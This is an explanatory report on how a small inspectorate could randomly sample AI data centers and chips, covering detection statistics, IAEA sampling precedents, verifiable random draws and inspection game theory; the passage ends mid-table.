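# Random inspection of AI data centers by a small inspectorate

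## What would inspectors check, and how few of them are there?

Random inspection means enforcing a rule by checking only some of the places it covers, chosen at random. Tax authorities and customs services work partly this way because they could never examine every return or open every container. For artificial intelligence (AI), inspectors would visit randomly chosen data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

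Inspectors would look for AI chips, specialized processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Chips are probably the easiest input to an AI model for a government to count. Unlike software, which crosses borders unseen, they are physical objects, each typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, and few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate the most advanced chips at fewer than 20.

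The inspectorate, which may be national or international, works from a list of the data centers and chips that operators (the companies or states that run the data centers) have reported to it. A data center on the list is a declared site. Unreported chips and buildings are a separate problem, because a random draw from the list cannot select them.

### Location and use

An operator that reports its chips claims that they are in a particular building. It may also claim that they are not doing forbidden work, such as a large training run hidden from the regulator. The claim about location is much easier to test.

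US export controls already restrict where advanced chips may go. In one alleged breach, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers made by the US company Super Micro to China through firms in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Inspectors visiting the stated address of such servers would check whether they are there. If the list shows 20,000 chips in a building and the inspectors can find only 18,000, the operator would have to explain where the other 2,000 are, whatever they are being used for.

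Use is harder to check because it leaves little to see. The usual measure is the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second in the 8-bit number format now common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed would perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to train a large model. The same chips could instead be used to answer customers' questions for those 30 days, and a person walking through the hall would notice no difference.

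Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish two problems with verifying use. An operator may falsely describe work it reports, or it may run work it never reports. To rule out unreported work, an inspectorate has to account for everything the known data centers do and satisfy itself that no hidden ones exist. A rule about use therefore depends on a rule about location, because inspectors cannot say what all the chips are doing until they know where the chips are.

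Scher and Thiergart warn against monitoring only the largest data centers and ignoring small ones. Engineers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centers far apart work on one model. A few sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a run that none could manage alone. Large runs happen in large data centers while they are legal, but a ban would give operators a reason to spread them across smaller sites.

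### What happens on a visit

Inspectors would arrive at a declared site on short notice with the part of the list that covers the building. They would count racks and servers and compare the totals with the list, then draw serial numbers from it at random and ask to see those chips. It also makes sense to choose installed chips and look them up on the list, since this can expose hardware that the operator never declared. The operator could answer the whole request in minutes with a software query, but the inspectors would then be relying on the operator's own software, so they have to check at least some of the chips by eye.

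The inspectors also look for tampering. Broken seals, gaps in camera footage and opened server enclosures suggest that chips were added or removed between visits. Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras and perimeter controls where routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved.

To check how the chips were used, inspectors examine logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. In this method, called compute accounting, the operator tries to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder is too small for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs and known idle time explain 6.9 million of these, the remaining 300,000, about 4 percent, are too few for the large run described above.

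The weakness is plain enough: the operator wrote the logs. Researchers have proposed several ways to test them.

- **Re-running.** The inspectorate repeats a sample of the logged jobs on a computing cluster that both sides trust and compares the results.
- **Outside measurement.** Devices attached to the machines record network traffic or power draw, and analysts check whether the readings fit the jobs in the log.
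- **Bandwidth limits.** The inspectorate has the operator restrict the data flowing in and out of each group of chips, say 128 at a time. The trickle that remains is enough for a chatbot's text and far too little for a share in distributed training.

Scher and Thiergart find the bandwidth limit especially promising because it requires only minor changes to existing equipment and doesn't require seeing the operator's code. It does require physical access and continued monitoring.

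Some schemes would replace the visit with a remote check of a chip's location. The chip answers signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, so an operator that extracted the key could have a machine elsewhere answer in its place.

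| Check | Claim it tests | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and matching serial numbers | Location | Ready, given access to the building (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Cameras and seals between visits | Location | Ready, with precedents in nuclear treaties (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Remote location reports from the chip | Location | At least two years away in November 2024, if it is to withstand a capable state (Scher and Thiergart) |
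| Reading logs and adding up chip-hours | Use | Possible now, but weak without a test of the logs |
| Re-running logged jobs | Use | Needs trusted clusters that someone has yet to build (Baker and colleagues) |
| Network taps and power sensors | Use | Research and engineering problems remained open in 2025 (Baker and colleagues) |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Both | Ready, effect uncertain (Baker and colleagues) |

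The estimate for remote location was at least two years, and two years have only just passed. Both papers also assume a state willing to spend heavily on deceiving the inspectors. Weaker tools would probably work better against an ordinary company with auditors, a legal department and employees who change jobs. Even so, an inspectorate founded tomorrow could check location reasonably well, but to check use, it would depend for some time on paperwork and on people willing to talk.

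### How many sites and chips there are

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch is a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. On November 18, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which plots Epoch's data, showed 96 sites, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction.

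The true number of sites is higher, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are likely to be smaller ones, below 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage and are harder to spot from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page describes an older Epoch database of over 500 clusters of AI chips, but a cluster is not the same as a site. Inspectors may also have to visit several buildings at any one of the 99 sites, because Epoch counts neighboring buildings under one owner or operator as a single data center, typically when they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

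A new chip does the work of several old ones, so counting chips requires a common unit. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. That figure is already out of date, because the world's stock tripled during 2025 and has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents.

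Five sites make up 28 percent of the power capacity that Epoch AI tracks. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene in Texas has 1,019,000, the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has 818,000, and Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta have about 770,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

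Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Concentrated ownership helps an inspectorate because a handful of companies could supply most of the list. But there would still be many smaller sites, where a missing batch of chips would attract the least attention.

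### How many inspectors there are

The nearest thing to an AI chip inspectorate today is probably the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of sensitive goods. Its officials carry out end-use checks, in which they visit foreign buyers to see whether they are who they say they are and whether the goods have stayed where they should. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries, of which 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped.

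That comes to about 25 checks per country per year, and they cover every kind of controlled item. The convictions BIS obtained that year involved aircraft parts, toxins, firearms and a machine tool bound for Russia. BIS also handled about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or about 17 for each check. The comparison is loose, because the two years only partly overlap and many exports need no license, but it gives a fair sense of how much of this trade proceeds on paperwork alone.

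Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. An officer who completes three checks a week for 48 weeks does 144 a year, so 11 or 12 officers could do them all. At one check a week, it would take 34. Both paces are assumptions, but a total in the hundreds seems unlikely, and these officers also have other duties. BIS says a major increase in its enforcement staff is under way in 2026.

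An end-use check is also a much smaller job than inspecting a big data center. A site of one million H100-equivalents that consists entirely of TPUv7s holds about 435,000 physical chips. If an inspector needed only ten seconds to find and read each serial number, which is optimistic for parts inside closed servers, a complete count would take about 1,200 hours, or 150 working days. The operator would be adding and replacing hardware during that time, so the count would be out of date before it was finished.

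### Why a sample can stand in for a full check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of trying to check them all. In the earlier example of a building with 20,000 chips on the list and 2,000 of them gone, an inspector who draws one serial number at random has a 90 percent chance of finding that chip in its place, and learns very little. But the chance that every chip drawn is present falls with each draw, to about 4 percent after 30. An inspector who checks just 30 of the 20,000 chips therefore has about a 96 percent chance of discovering the shortage.

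The size of a data center hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to check, because the chance of finding a missing chip depends on the share that is missing. If 20,000 of 200,000 listed chips are gone, 30 random draws work as well as they would at a smaller site with 10% missing. A small inspectorate therefore has some chance of keeping up with an industry that doubles its output every nine months.

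This works only if the draw is random and the operator doesn't know the result in advance. If the operator chooses which 30 chips to show, inspectors learn only that it has those 30. Sampling is also poor at detecting small losses. If 20 chips had left the building instead of 2,000, the same 30 draws would miss the loss 97 times in 100. That may be tolerable if the rule is meant to prevent giant training runs, for which 20 chips are of no use, but less so if it bans diverting any chips to a particular country.

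The same reasoning applies to choosing which sites to visit, but the odds are worse. Suppose there are 300 declared sites, 30 large and 270 small. These figures are invented but roughly realistic. The total is about three times what Epoch tracks, which leaves room for smaller sites missing from its database, and the split reflects the fact that a few big campuses hold a large part of the chips. If an inspectorate could make 30 visits a year and chose at random from all 300 sites, each site would have a 10 percent chance of being visited. If a single operator were cheating at a single site, the inspectors would probably not visit it that year.

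They could instead visit all 30 large sites every year and none of the small ones, but then anyone planning a distributed training run would know to use small sites. Or they could split the visits evenly, with 15 to large sites and 15 to small ones. A large site would then have a 50 percent chance of a visit and a small one less than 6 percent. In each case the chance of being caught is lower than the chance of being visited, because inspectors may visit the right site and still miss the violation.

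## How many sites and chips must be sampled to find a violation?

Suppose that two of ten declared sites are breaking a rule and an inspectorate can visit three. The first visit has an 8 in 10 chance of going to a compliant site. If it does, seven of the nine remaining sites are compliant, so the second visit has a 7 in 9 chance of finding nothing. If that visit also finds nothing, the third has a 6 in 8 chance of doing the same. Multiplying these gives a 47 percent chance that all three visits find nothing, so the inspectors find at least one violation 53 percent of the time.

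The same calculation works for a list of any length. Let N be the number of items on the list, d the number of bad ones and n the number that inspectors draw, never taking the same item twice. The chance P of finding at least one bad item is

P = 1 − (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula and usually write it as P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n). C(N, n) is the number of possible samples of n items from the list, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples with no bad items. An item can be a data center or a chip. The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be selected and that inspectors always recognize a bad item when they see it.

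An inspectorate planning its year has the opposite problem. It knows what detection probability it wants and needs to find n, and the hypergeometric formula doesn't rearrange neatly. Planners use a shortcut. Each bad item stays out of the sample with a chance of 1 − n/N. If the d bad items did so independently of one another, all of them would stay out with a chance of (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting that equal to 1 − P and solving for n gives

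n = N × (1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/d</sup>)

rounded up to a whole number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has used this formula since at least 1982. In a worked example from that year's technical manual, IAEA (1982) takes 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. Anyone who wanted 1,500 kilograms would have to empty 75 of them, and inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of noticing have to check 470.

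The shortcut gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats the bad items as independent. In fact, when one is left out of the sample, the next is slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is never more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* that the shortcut suited inspectors with hand-held calculators, and they prefer the exact calculation now that a computer can do it. The excess hardly matters when checking serial numbers, but three extra site visits could take up a large part of a small inspectorate's year, so it should probably use the exact formula for sites.

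Both formulas need a value for d, so someone has to decide how large a violation must be to matter. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one nuclear explosive. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that each hold 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so a diverter would have to take 15 assemblies, and checking five gives inspectors a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion. A rule about AI chips would need its own threshold, such as the number of chips that a forbidden training run requires.

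### One bad site or ten

If an inspectorate visits 15 of 300 declared sites a year, chosen at random, and one site is in violation, it has a 5 percent chance of finding that site in a given year. If ten sites are in violation, it has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one.

The odds of detection are much better for chips. If a data center has 50,000 chips on the list and 500 of them are missing, the shortcut gives a sample of 299, so inspectors need to check the serial numbers of only 0.6 percent of the chips for a 95 percent chance of detection.

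The table applies the shortcut to the list of 300 sites. Its three columns are for the detection probabilities that the IAEA calls low, medium and high. According to Geist, the IAEA wants the high level for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and the medium level for material that is further from use in a weapon.

| Bad sites among 300 | Visits for 20% | Visits for 50% | Visits for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
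| 1 | 60 | 150 | 270 |
| 3 | 22 | 62 | 161 |
| 10 | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

Sampling is much better at finding violations spread over many items than a single hidden one. If one of the 50,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would have a 0.6 percent chance of finding the gap, and inspectors would need 47,500 checks for a 95 percent chance. When d is 1, the share of the list they must check equals the detection probability they want.

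*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers this problem in orbit, where the violation might be a single nuclear warhead in a constellation of thousands of satellites. The paper plans for inspection spacecraft to examine every satellite, for a 90 percent chance of finding the warhead. It calculates that 67 awkward targets, 0.8 percent of the total, would take 16 percent of the effort, and argues for checking those by other means. A data center inspectorate might do the same with a few sites that are unusually remote or secret.

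### Sites first, then chips

When a data center has lost 500 chips, the loss is easier to find because many chips are missing, but harder to find because they are all missing from one site. Inspectors have to pick the right site and then a missing chip within it, which statisticians call two-stage sampling. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this as a standard plan for items in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

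The overall detection probability is the probability that inspectors visit the violating site times the probability that they find the violation once there. With 15 visits among 300 sites and 300 chips checked per visit, this is 5 percent times 95 percent, or about 4.8 percent. Checking all 50,000 chips at the site would raise it only to 5 percent, because the inspectors would still have only a 5 percent chance of visiting that site.

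A small inspectorate should therefore be wary of long, thorough visits. Fifteen visits with 300 checks each come to 4,500 checks. If the inspectors spread the same 4,500 checks over 30 sites, a visit to a site with missing chips would detect them only 78 percent of the time, but the overall detection probability would rise to 7.8 percent. With 45 sites and 100 checks at each, it would be 9.5 percent. Travel and negotiating access limit how widely inspectors can spread their checks, since a visit takes most of a day or more however few chips they check.

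Repeating the draw also raises the chance of visiting a cheating site. Suppose the inspectorate draws 15 sites every quarter, each time from the full list of 300. A site that cheats all year has a 95 percent chance of being missed in each draw, and a chance of 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81.5 percent, of being missed in all four. The inspectors therefore have about an 18.5 percent chance of visiting it at least once. The improvement comes from making 60 visits instead of 15. Spreading the original 15 visits over four quarters would leave the chance at about 5 percent.

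A single draw of 60 different sites would do slightly better, at 20 percent, because it wastes no visits on repeats. But an operator whose site was visited in January would know it was safe until December, and could use that knowledge to plan around the inspectors. Keeping every site at risk seems worth the loss of 1.5 percentage points. The chance of having visited a site that cheats continuously still doesn't pass one half until the 14th quarter, three and a half years in.

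### Giving large sites more of the visits

In the calculations so far, a hall with 5,000 chips has the same chance of a visit as a campus with a million. An inspectorate can correct this by dividing the list of sites into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately, as in the earlier split of visits between 30 large and 270 small sites. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA puts large and small items in different strata, so that the items in each hold similar amounts of nuclear material and inspectors can measure them in similar ways.

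The 1982 manual shows that an operator gains nothing by splitting a violation between strata if each stratum's sample is big enough to catch the violation with the desired probability when all of it is in that stratum. Suppose the desired probability is 95 percent, and the operator takes 40 percent of the chips it wants from one stratum and 60 percent from another. Its chance of escaping detection is 0.05<sup>0.4</sup>, or 30 percent, in the first stratum and 0.05<sup>0.6</sup>, or 17 percent, in the second. Its chance of escaping in both is 5 percent, the same as if it had taken all the chips from one stratum.

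That result simplifies practice by treating the number of bad items as if it could be a fraction and by assuming that inspectors notice every bad item they check. Bevill and colleagues analyze an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant where inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. The diverter does best by taking about 80 percent of a significant quantity from the enriched stock, almost exactly what one cylinder holds, and the rest from depleted uranium. The inspectors catch this only 11.2 percent of the time. A planner therefore has to search for the split between strata that is hardest to detect and can't rely on testing each stratum alone.

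The inspectorate can give every site its own visit probability, in proportion to its computing capacity, instead of grouping sites into a few strata. With 15 visits, a site's visit probability is 15 times its share of the total capacity on the list. Suppose the 300 sites hold 20 million H100-equivalents (an invented total), including 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2's share is 7.4 percent, and 15 times that is 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the inspectors visit Colossus 2 every year and divide the other 14 visits among the remaining sites by the same rule. Stargate Abilene, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, then has a 77 percent chance of a visit, a site with 50,000 has just under 4 percent, and a site with 5,000 has about 0.4 percent.

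Under this rule, inspectors are certain to visit any site that holds more than one-fifteenth of the capacity. With 30 visits, the threshold falls to one-thirtieth, about 667,000 H100-equivalents, and the five largest campuses that Epoch AI tracks would all exceed it.

Below that line, weighting a site's chance of a visit by its size gives every chip on the list about the same chance of being checked, if the chips are all one type and inspectors check the same number at each site. A site with ten times as many chips is ten times as likely to get a visit, but each of its chips is then a tenth as likely to be among the 300 drawn.

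The IAEA manual derives nearly the same rule from game theory. It assumes a diverter who picks the plan that is hardest to detect and an inspector who chooses sample sizes to make even that plan as risky as possible. The inspector does best by sampling each stratum in proportion to the material it holds. In one example, a stratum of 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms and another of 47,760 containers of 5 kilograms hold almost the same amount of uranium, so they get almost the same number of checks, 479 and 477, even though the second has nearly four times as many containers.

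Size-weighting nearly exempts small sites, though, which is a problem if training runs are distributed over many of them, as Scher and Thiergart warn. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) requires that any item that could be the bad one keep some chance of inspection. An inspectorate could set aside three of its 15 visits for an equal-probability draw among the 200 smallest sites, which would give each a chance of at least 1.5 percent. That is still low, but if ten small sites worked together, the chance that at least one would be inspected would be about ten times as high.

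### What a clean sample proves

Most visits will probably find no violation, and the inspectorate must then report what the clean checks show. If 1 percent of the chips in a building were missing, the chance that 300 random checks would all come back clean is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9 percent. So after 300 clean checks, inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of the chips are missing. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives this limit approximately, so 30 clean checks would put it at about 10 percent.

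A clean sample cannot prove that no chips are missing. One percent of 50,000 chips is 500. If only 100 were missing, 300 random checks would still all come back clean 55 percent of the time.

The probability that an operator is honest after a clean inspection depends on how much reason the inspectors had to suspect a violation beforehand, so 95 percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent probability of honesty. If they initially thought it equally likely that 1 percent of the chips were missing and that none were, 300 clean checks would lower the probability of a shortage from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If they had started at 10 percent, the same checks would lower it to about 0.5 percent.

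The evidence is much weaker for whole sites. After 15 clean visits to a list of 300, as many as 53 sites could still be bad at 95 percent confidence, so the visits rule out little besides widespread cheating. The divide-by-3 rule would have given 60, mainly because it is a rough approximation that works poorly for as few as 15 checks. With 300 checks the error is too small to matter. Shortcuts can also go wrong when the whole list is short. In *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability*, Darby found that one of Sandia National Laboratories' techniques for planning tests of US nuclear weapons gave too few tests, an error that matters for a small stockpile but not for a large one.

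### Checks that miss

All of these figures assume that inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing. But the operator might put a dead board in the slot or copy the serial number of a chip that is elsewhere. The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a bad item with the chance of identifying it as bad.

Suppose that a check on a missing chip reveals the problem only half the time. Then 300 checks do the work of about 150, the visit detection rate falls from 95 to 78 percent, and inspectors need about 600 checks to bring it back. A clean sample of 300 now bounds the missing share at 2 percent instead of 1. The overall chances fall too, for a violation in which each bad site has lost 1 percent of its chips:

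| 15 visits to 300 sites | Every visit to a bad site finds the violation | 300 perfect chip checks per visit | 300 checks that each miss half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad site, one draw | 5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Ten bad sites, one draw | 41% | 39% | 33% |
| One bad site, four quarterly draws | 18.5% | 17.7% | 14.7% |

These losses are modest because the misses are independent, so one check may succeed where another failed. Errors that repeat are far more dangerous. If a counterfeit label passes the scanner once, it will pass every time, and the visit detection rate is zero however many labels the inspectors read. The IAEA therefore uses several methods on the same stock, with many quick checks and a few slow, precise ones. In one of Geist's examples, with 200 items and a target of 50 percent, inspectors test six items for the presence of nuclear material, measure three roughly and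 analyze one precisely. At a data center, they might read 300 serial numbers and then have 20 of those chips run a short computation, which a dead board couldn't do.

Checks can also flag honest sites. Technicians often replace broken boards, and some replacements won't be on the list yet when inspectors arrive. If 1 percent of the entries at an honest site are out of date, 300 checks will find at least one mismatch 95 percent of the time, just as they would if 1 percent of the chips had been stolen. An inspectorate that treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse nearly every such site. Inspectors need to give operators time to explain mismatches, and to check a second, larger sample when the explanation is weak.

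### When the draw is not random

The formulas hold only if every item on the list has its stated chance of selection. In practice, inspectors may favor racks near the door or at eye level. They may also take every tenth rack to save time, which lets an operator who learns the starting point work out the whole sample. And no sample can include a chip or site that is missing from the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors' worst failures involved such omissions.

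Inspectors should draw 300 servers and read one chip in each, rather than read every chip in fewer servers. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and an operator who removes chips will often remove whole servers, so the missing chips are clustered. If 1 percent of the servers are gone, reading 300 chips in 300 servers has a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. Reading 300 chips in 38 servers gives only 38 independent draws, which lowers the chance to 32 percent.

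An operator with two sites could also move chips from one to the other between inspections, so that inspectors count the same chips twice. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and the IAEA counters it by inspecting both facilities at the same time or within a short period.

### A draw that neither side can rig

Even a random draw can look rigged. If an inspectorate draws 15 of 300 sites each quarter, about four sites a year will be picked two or more times by chance, and their operators may well suspect they were targeted. Chile's Comptroller General, which picks public officials for audit at random, faced accusations of political persecution for this reason. According to *Why Me?*, an article on the University of Chile's random-number service, the agency responded with a pilot program that makes its selections using the university's public random numbers. *Achieving transparency in public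 decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, a thesis from the same university, describes the working prototype, which produces data with each selection that outsiders can use to check the result.

Such a service is called a randomness beacon. The Chilean one publishes a new 512-bit number every minute, signed and linked to the numbers before it so that nobody can alter an old one unnoticed. NIST, the US standards agency, runs another with the University of Colorado Boulder that generates numbers by measuring pairs of entangled photons. In its first 40 days, that beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, so a treaty that relied on it would need a rule for when no number appears.

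To draw sites with a beacon, the inspectorate and the operators first fix the numbered list and the weight of each site. They also agree on a future moment, such as noon on March 1, and on a program that turns the beacon's number into a selection. When the number appears, anyone with the list can run the program and get the same sites. The list must be fixed before then because an operator that could still edit its entries after noon could try different versions until its bad site dropped out of the sample.

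The two sides can also make a random number themselves. To pick one site from 300, each seals a number between 1 and 300 in an envelope, and then both open them. If the inspectorate wrote 212 and the operator wrote 145, the sum is 357, which is more than 300, so they subtract 300 and visit site 57. As long as one side chose at random and neither saw the other's number first, the result is random whatever the other side did. The League of Entropy, a group of organizations that run a joint beacon, applies this principle with more participants, and *Why Me?* notes that its output is fair if at least one of them is honest.

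*Random Beacons*, a set of online notes on these methods, identifies the last envelope as the weak point, because whoever holds it can work out the result in advance and refuse to open it. If an operator with one bad site could force a single redraw this way, the chance of a visit to that site would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent (5 percent of 5 percent). The rules therefore have to penalize refusal, for example by letting the inspectorate choose the site whenever an operator backs out.

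Both methods tell the operator the result as soon as the inspectors know it. That does little harm when the inspectors are already in the building drawing serial numbers, because the operator can't put back 500 missing chips in ten minutes. But if operators learned on March 1 which sites inspectors would visit that spring, the inspections would no longer be at short notice.

The inspectorate can keep the sites secret by adding a secret number to the draw. Before March 1 it picks a long random number and gives the operators a digital fingerprint of it, which commits the inspectorate to the number without revealing it. The program then combines the secret number with the beacon's. The operators can't work out the selection without the secret number, and because the inspectorate chose that number before the beacon's existed, it can't steer the result. After the visits, the inspectorate reveals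 the secret number and the operators rerun the program to check the selection. The inspectorate has to reveal the number after every draw, even when the result is embarrassing, or it could hide the draws it had ignored.

A size-weighted draw could also reveal how much capacity each site has, which an operator may not want its competitors to know. NIST has sketched a solution for financial audits of officials, in which each official's chance of selection is proportional to a private risk score. Cryptographic proofs let outsiders confirm that the draw used the right scores without seeing them. Computing capacity could replace the risk score, but the inspectorate would still have to check that the reported capacities were accurate.

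## How should visits be randomized when operators plan around them?

Whether a 20 percent chance of detection is high enough depends on what the operator would gain by cheating and lose if caught. Operators can also learn which sites inspectors visit, how often, and sometimes how many visits the inspectorate has left this year, and adapt their plans. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else decides, treats the inspectorate and the operator as planners who each try to anticipate the other. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces this use of game theory to nuclear test ban studies that began around 1961.

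### When cheating stops paying

Suppose an operator gains g from a violation that inspectors miss and loses L from one that they catch. The detection probability, as before, is the visit probability p times the visit detection rate b. An operator that violates the rule can expect

(1 − pb) × g − pb × L

An operator that complies gets zero. Violating also yields zero on average when pb = g/(g + L), where p is the probability of a visit, b is the probability that a visit finds a violation, g is the gain from an undetected violation, and L is the loss from a detected one. Above this deterrence threshold, violating loses money on average. If g is 50 and L is 200, the threshold is 50/250, or 20 percent. If visits find 90 percent of violations, inspectors have to visit with a probability of about 22.2 percent to reach it.

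*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters, so the inspectorate can measure both in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

The logic comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In Becker's version the offender keeps the gain even when punished, which makes the threshold g/L, or 25 percent in the example. This version may fit some AI rules better, because a government can seize smuggled chips but may not be able to find every copy of a forbidden model.

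False accusations also raise the visit probability needed for deterrence, because an operator has less reason to comply if it may be accused anyway. If one visit in ten to an honest site ends in a false accusation that costs the operator 100, the required probability rises from 22.2 to 23.3 percent. If three visits in ten do, at a cost of 200 each, it rises to 30 percent.

### Why inspectors should announce the odds

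Suppose the inspectorate keeps its plans secret and decides afresh each year whether to visit a site. If the operator always complied, the inspectorate would have no reason to visit. But if it never visited, the operator would cheat, and a visit would then be worthwhile. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

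To see how much cheating remains, suppose the inspectorate loses 1 unit for each visit, 25 for each violation it misses, and 5 for each violation it catches, because the rule has failed to deter. A visit to a cheating site catches the violation nine times in ten, which reduces the inspectorate's expected loss by 18. Visiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 1 in 18. In equilibrium, the operator cheats exactly that often, 5.6 percent of the time, and the inspectorate visits 22.2 percent of the time.

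Raising the penalty doesn't reduce cheating. If the penalty L doubles to 400, the inspectorate needs to visit only 12.3 percent of the time to keep the operator undecided about whether to cheat, and it visits no more than that because visits cost money. The operator still cheats 5.6 percent of the time, because the violation rate depends only on the inspectorate's costs.

Avenhaus applies a similar game to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines exactly pay for the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets, so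 the checks weren't truly random.

The inspectorate can avoid this equilibrium by announcing its visit probability and binding itself to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) credits this idea, called inspector leadership, to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. In the example, the inspectorate announces a probability of 23 percent, just above the 22.2 percent that would leave the operator undecided, and uses a roulette wheel or another verifiable device to decide each visit. The operator knows that cheating loses money on average, so it complies every time. The inspectorate makes about as many visits as before, but its expected cost falls from 1.39 to 0.23 because visits are now its only cost.

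A promise to carry out random visits is hard to keep. Once every operator complies, visits find nothing, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. If operators think that the inspectorate will quietly skip visits, they will act as if it had never made the promise. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that an enforcer that can't commit does best with inspections at fixed, regular intervals, although it would do better if it could commit to random ones. Everyone notices when an inspector misses a scheduled visit, but outsiders can't tell whether the inspectorate skipped a random visit or the draw never called for one.

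The public draws described earlier help with this because they would expose a skipped visit. An enforcer can also commit itself through contracts with its staff, as *Commitment versus Flexibility* points out, but it may be unable to write contracts that depend on how common cheating turns out to be. An inspectorate that had hired people for 15 visits a year would then be limited to 15 even if cheating turned out to be common.

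### Dividing visits among 300 sites

When there are many sites, each has its own threshold, so the inspectorate works out the visit probability each one needs. The sum of these probabilities is the number of visits it has to make in an average year.

In the earlier example of 300 declared sites, 30 are large and 270 are small. We assume that a visit finds 90 percent of violations, that the gain from cheating is 50 at a large site and 5 at a small one, and that the penalty is 200 at either. A large site has a threshold of 50/250, or 20 percent, and needs a visit probability of 22.2 percent, so the 30 large sites need 6.7 visits a year. A small site has a threshold of 5/205, or 2.4 percent, and needs a visit probability of 2.7 percent, so the 270 small sites need 7.3 visits a year. About 14 visits a year are enough to deter all 300 operators.

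If the penalty is only 10, the same calculation gives about 128 visits.

| Penalty if caught (L) | Visit probability at a large site | Visit probability at a small site | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.6% | 37.0% | 128 |
| 50 | 55.6% | 10.1% | 44 |
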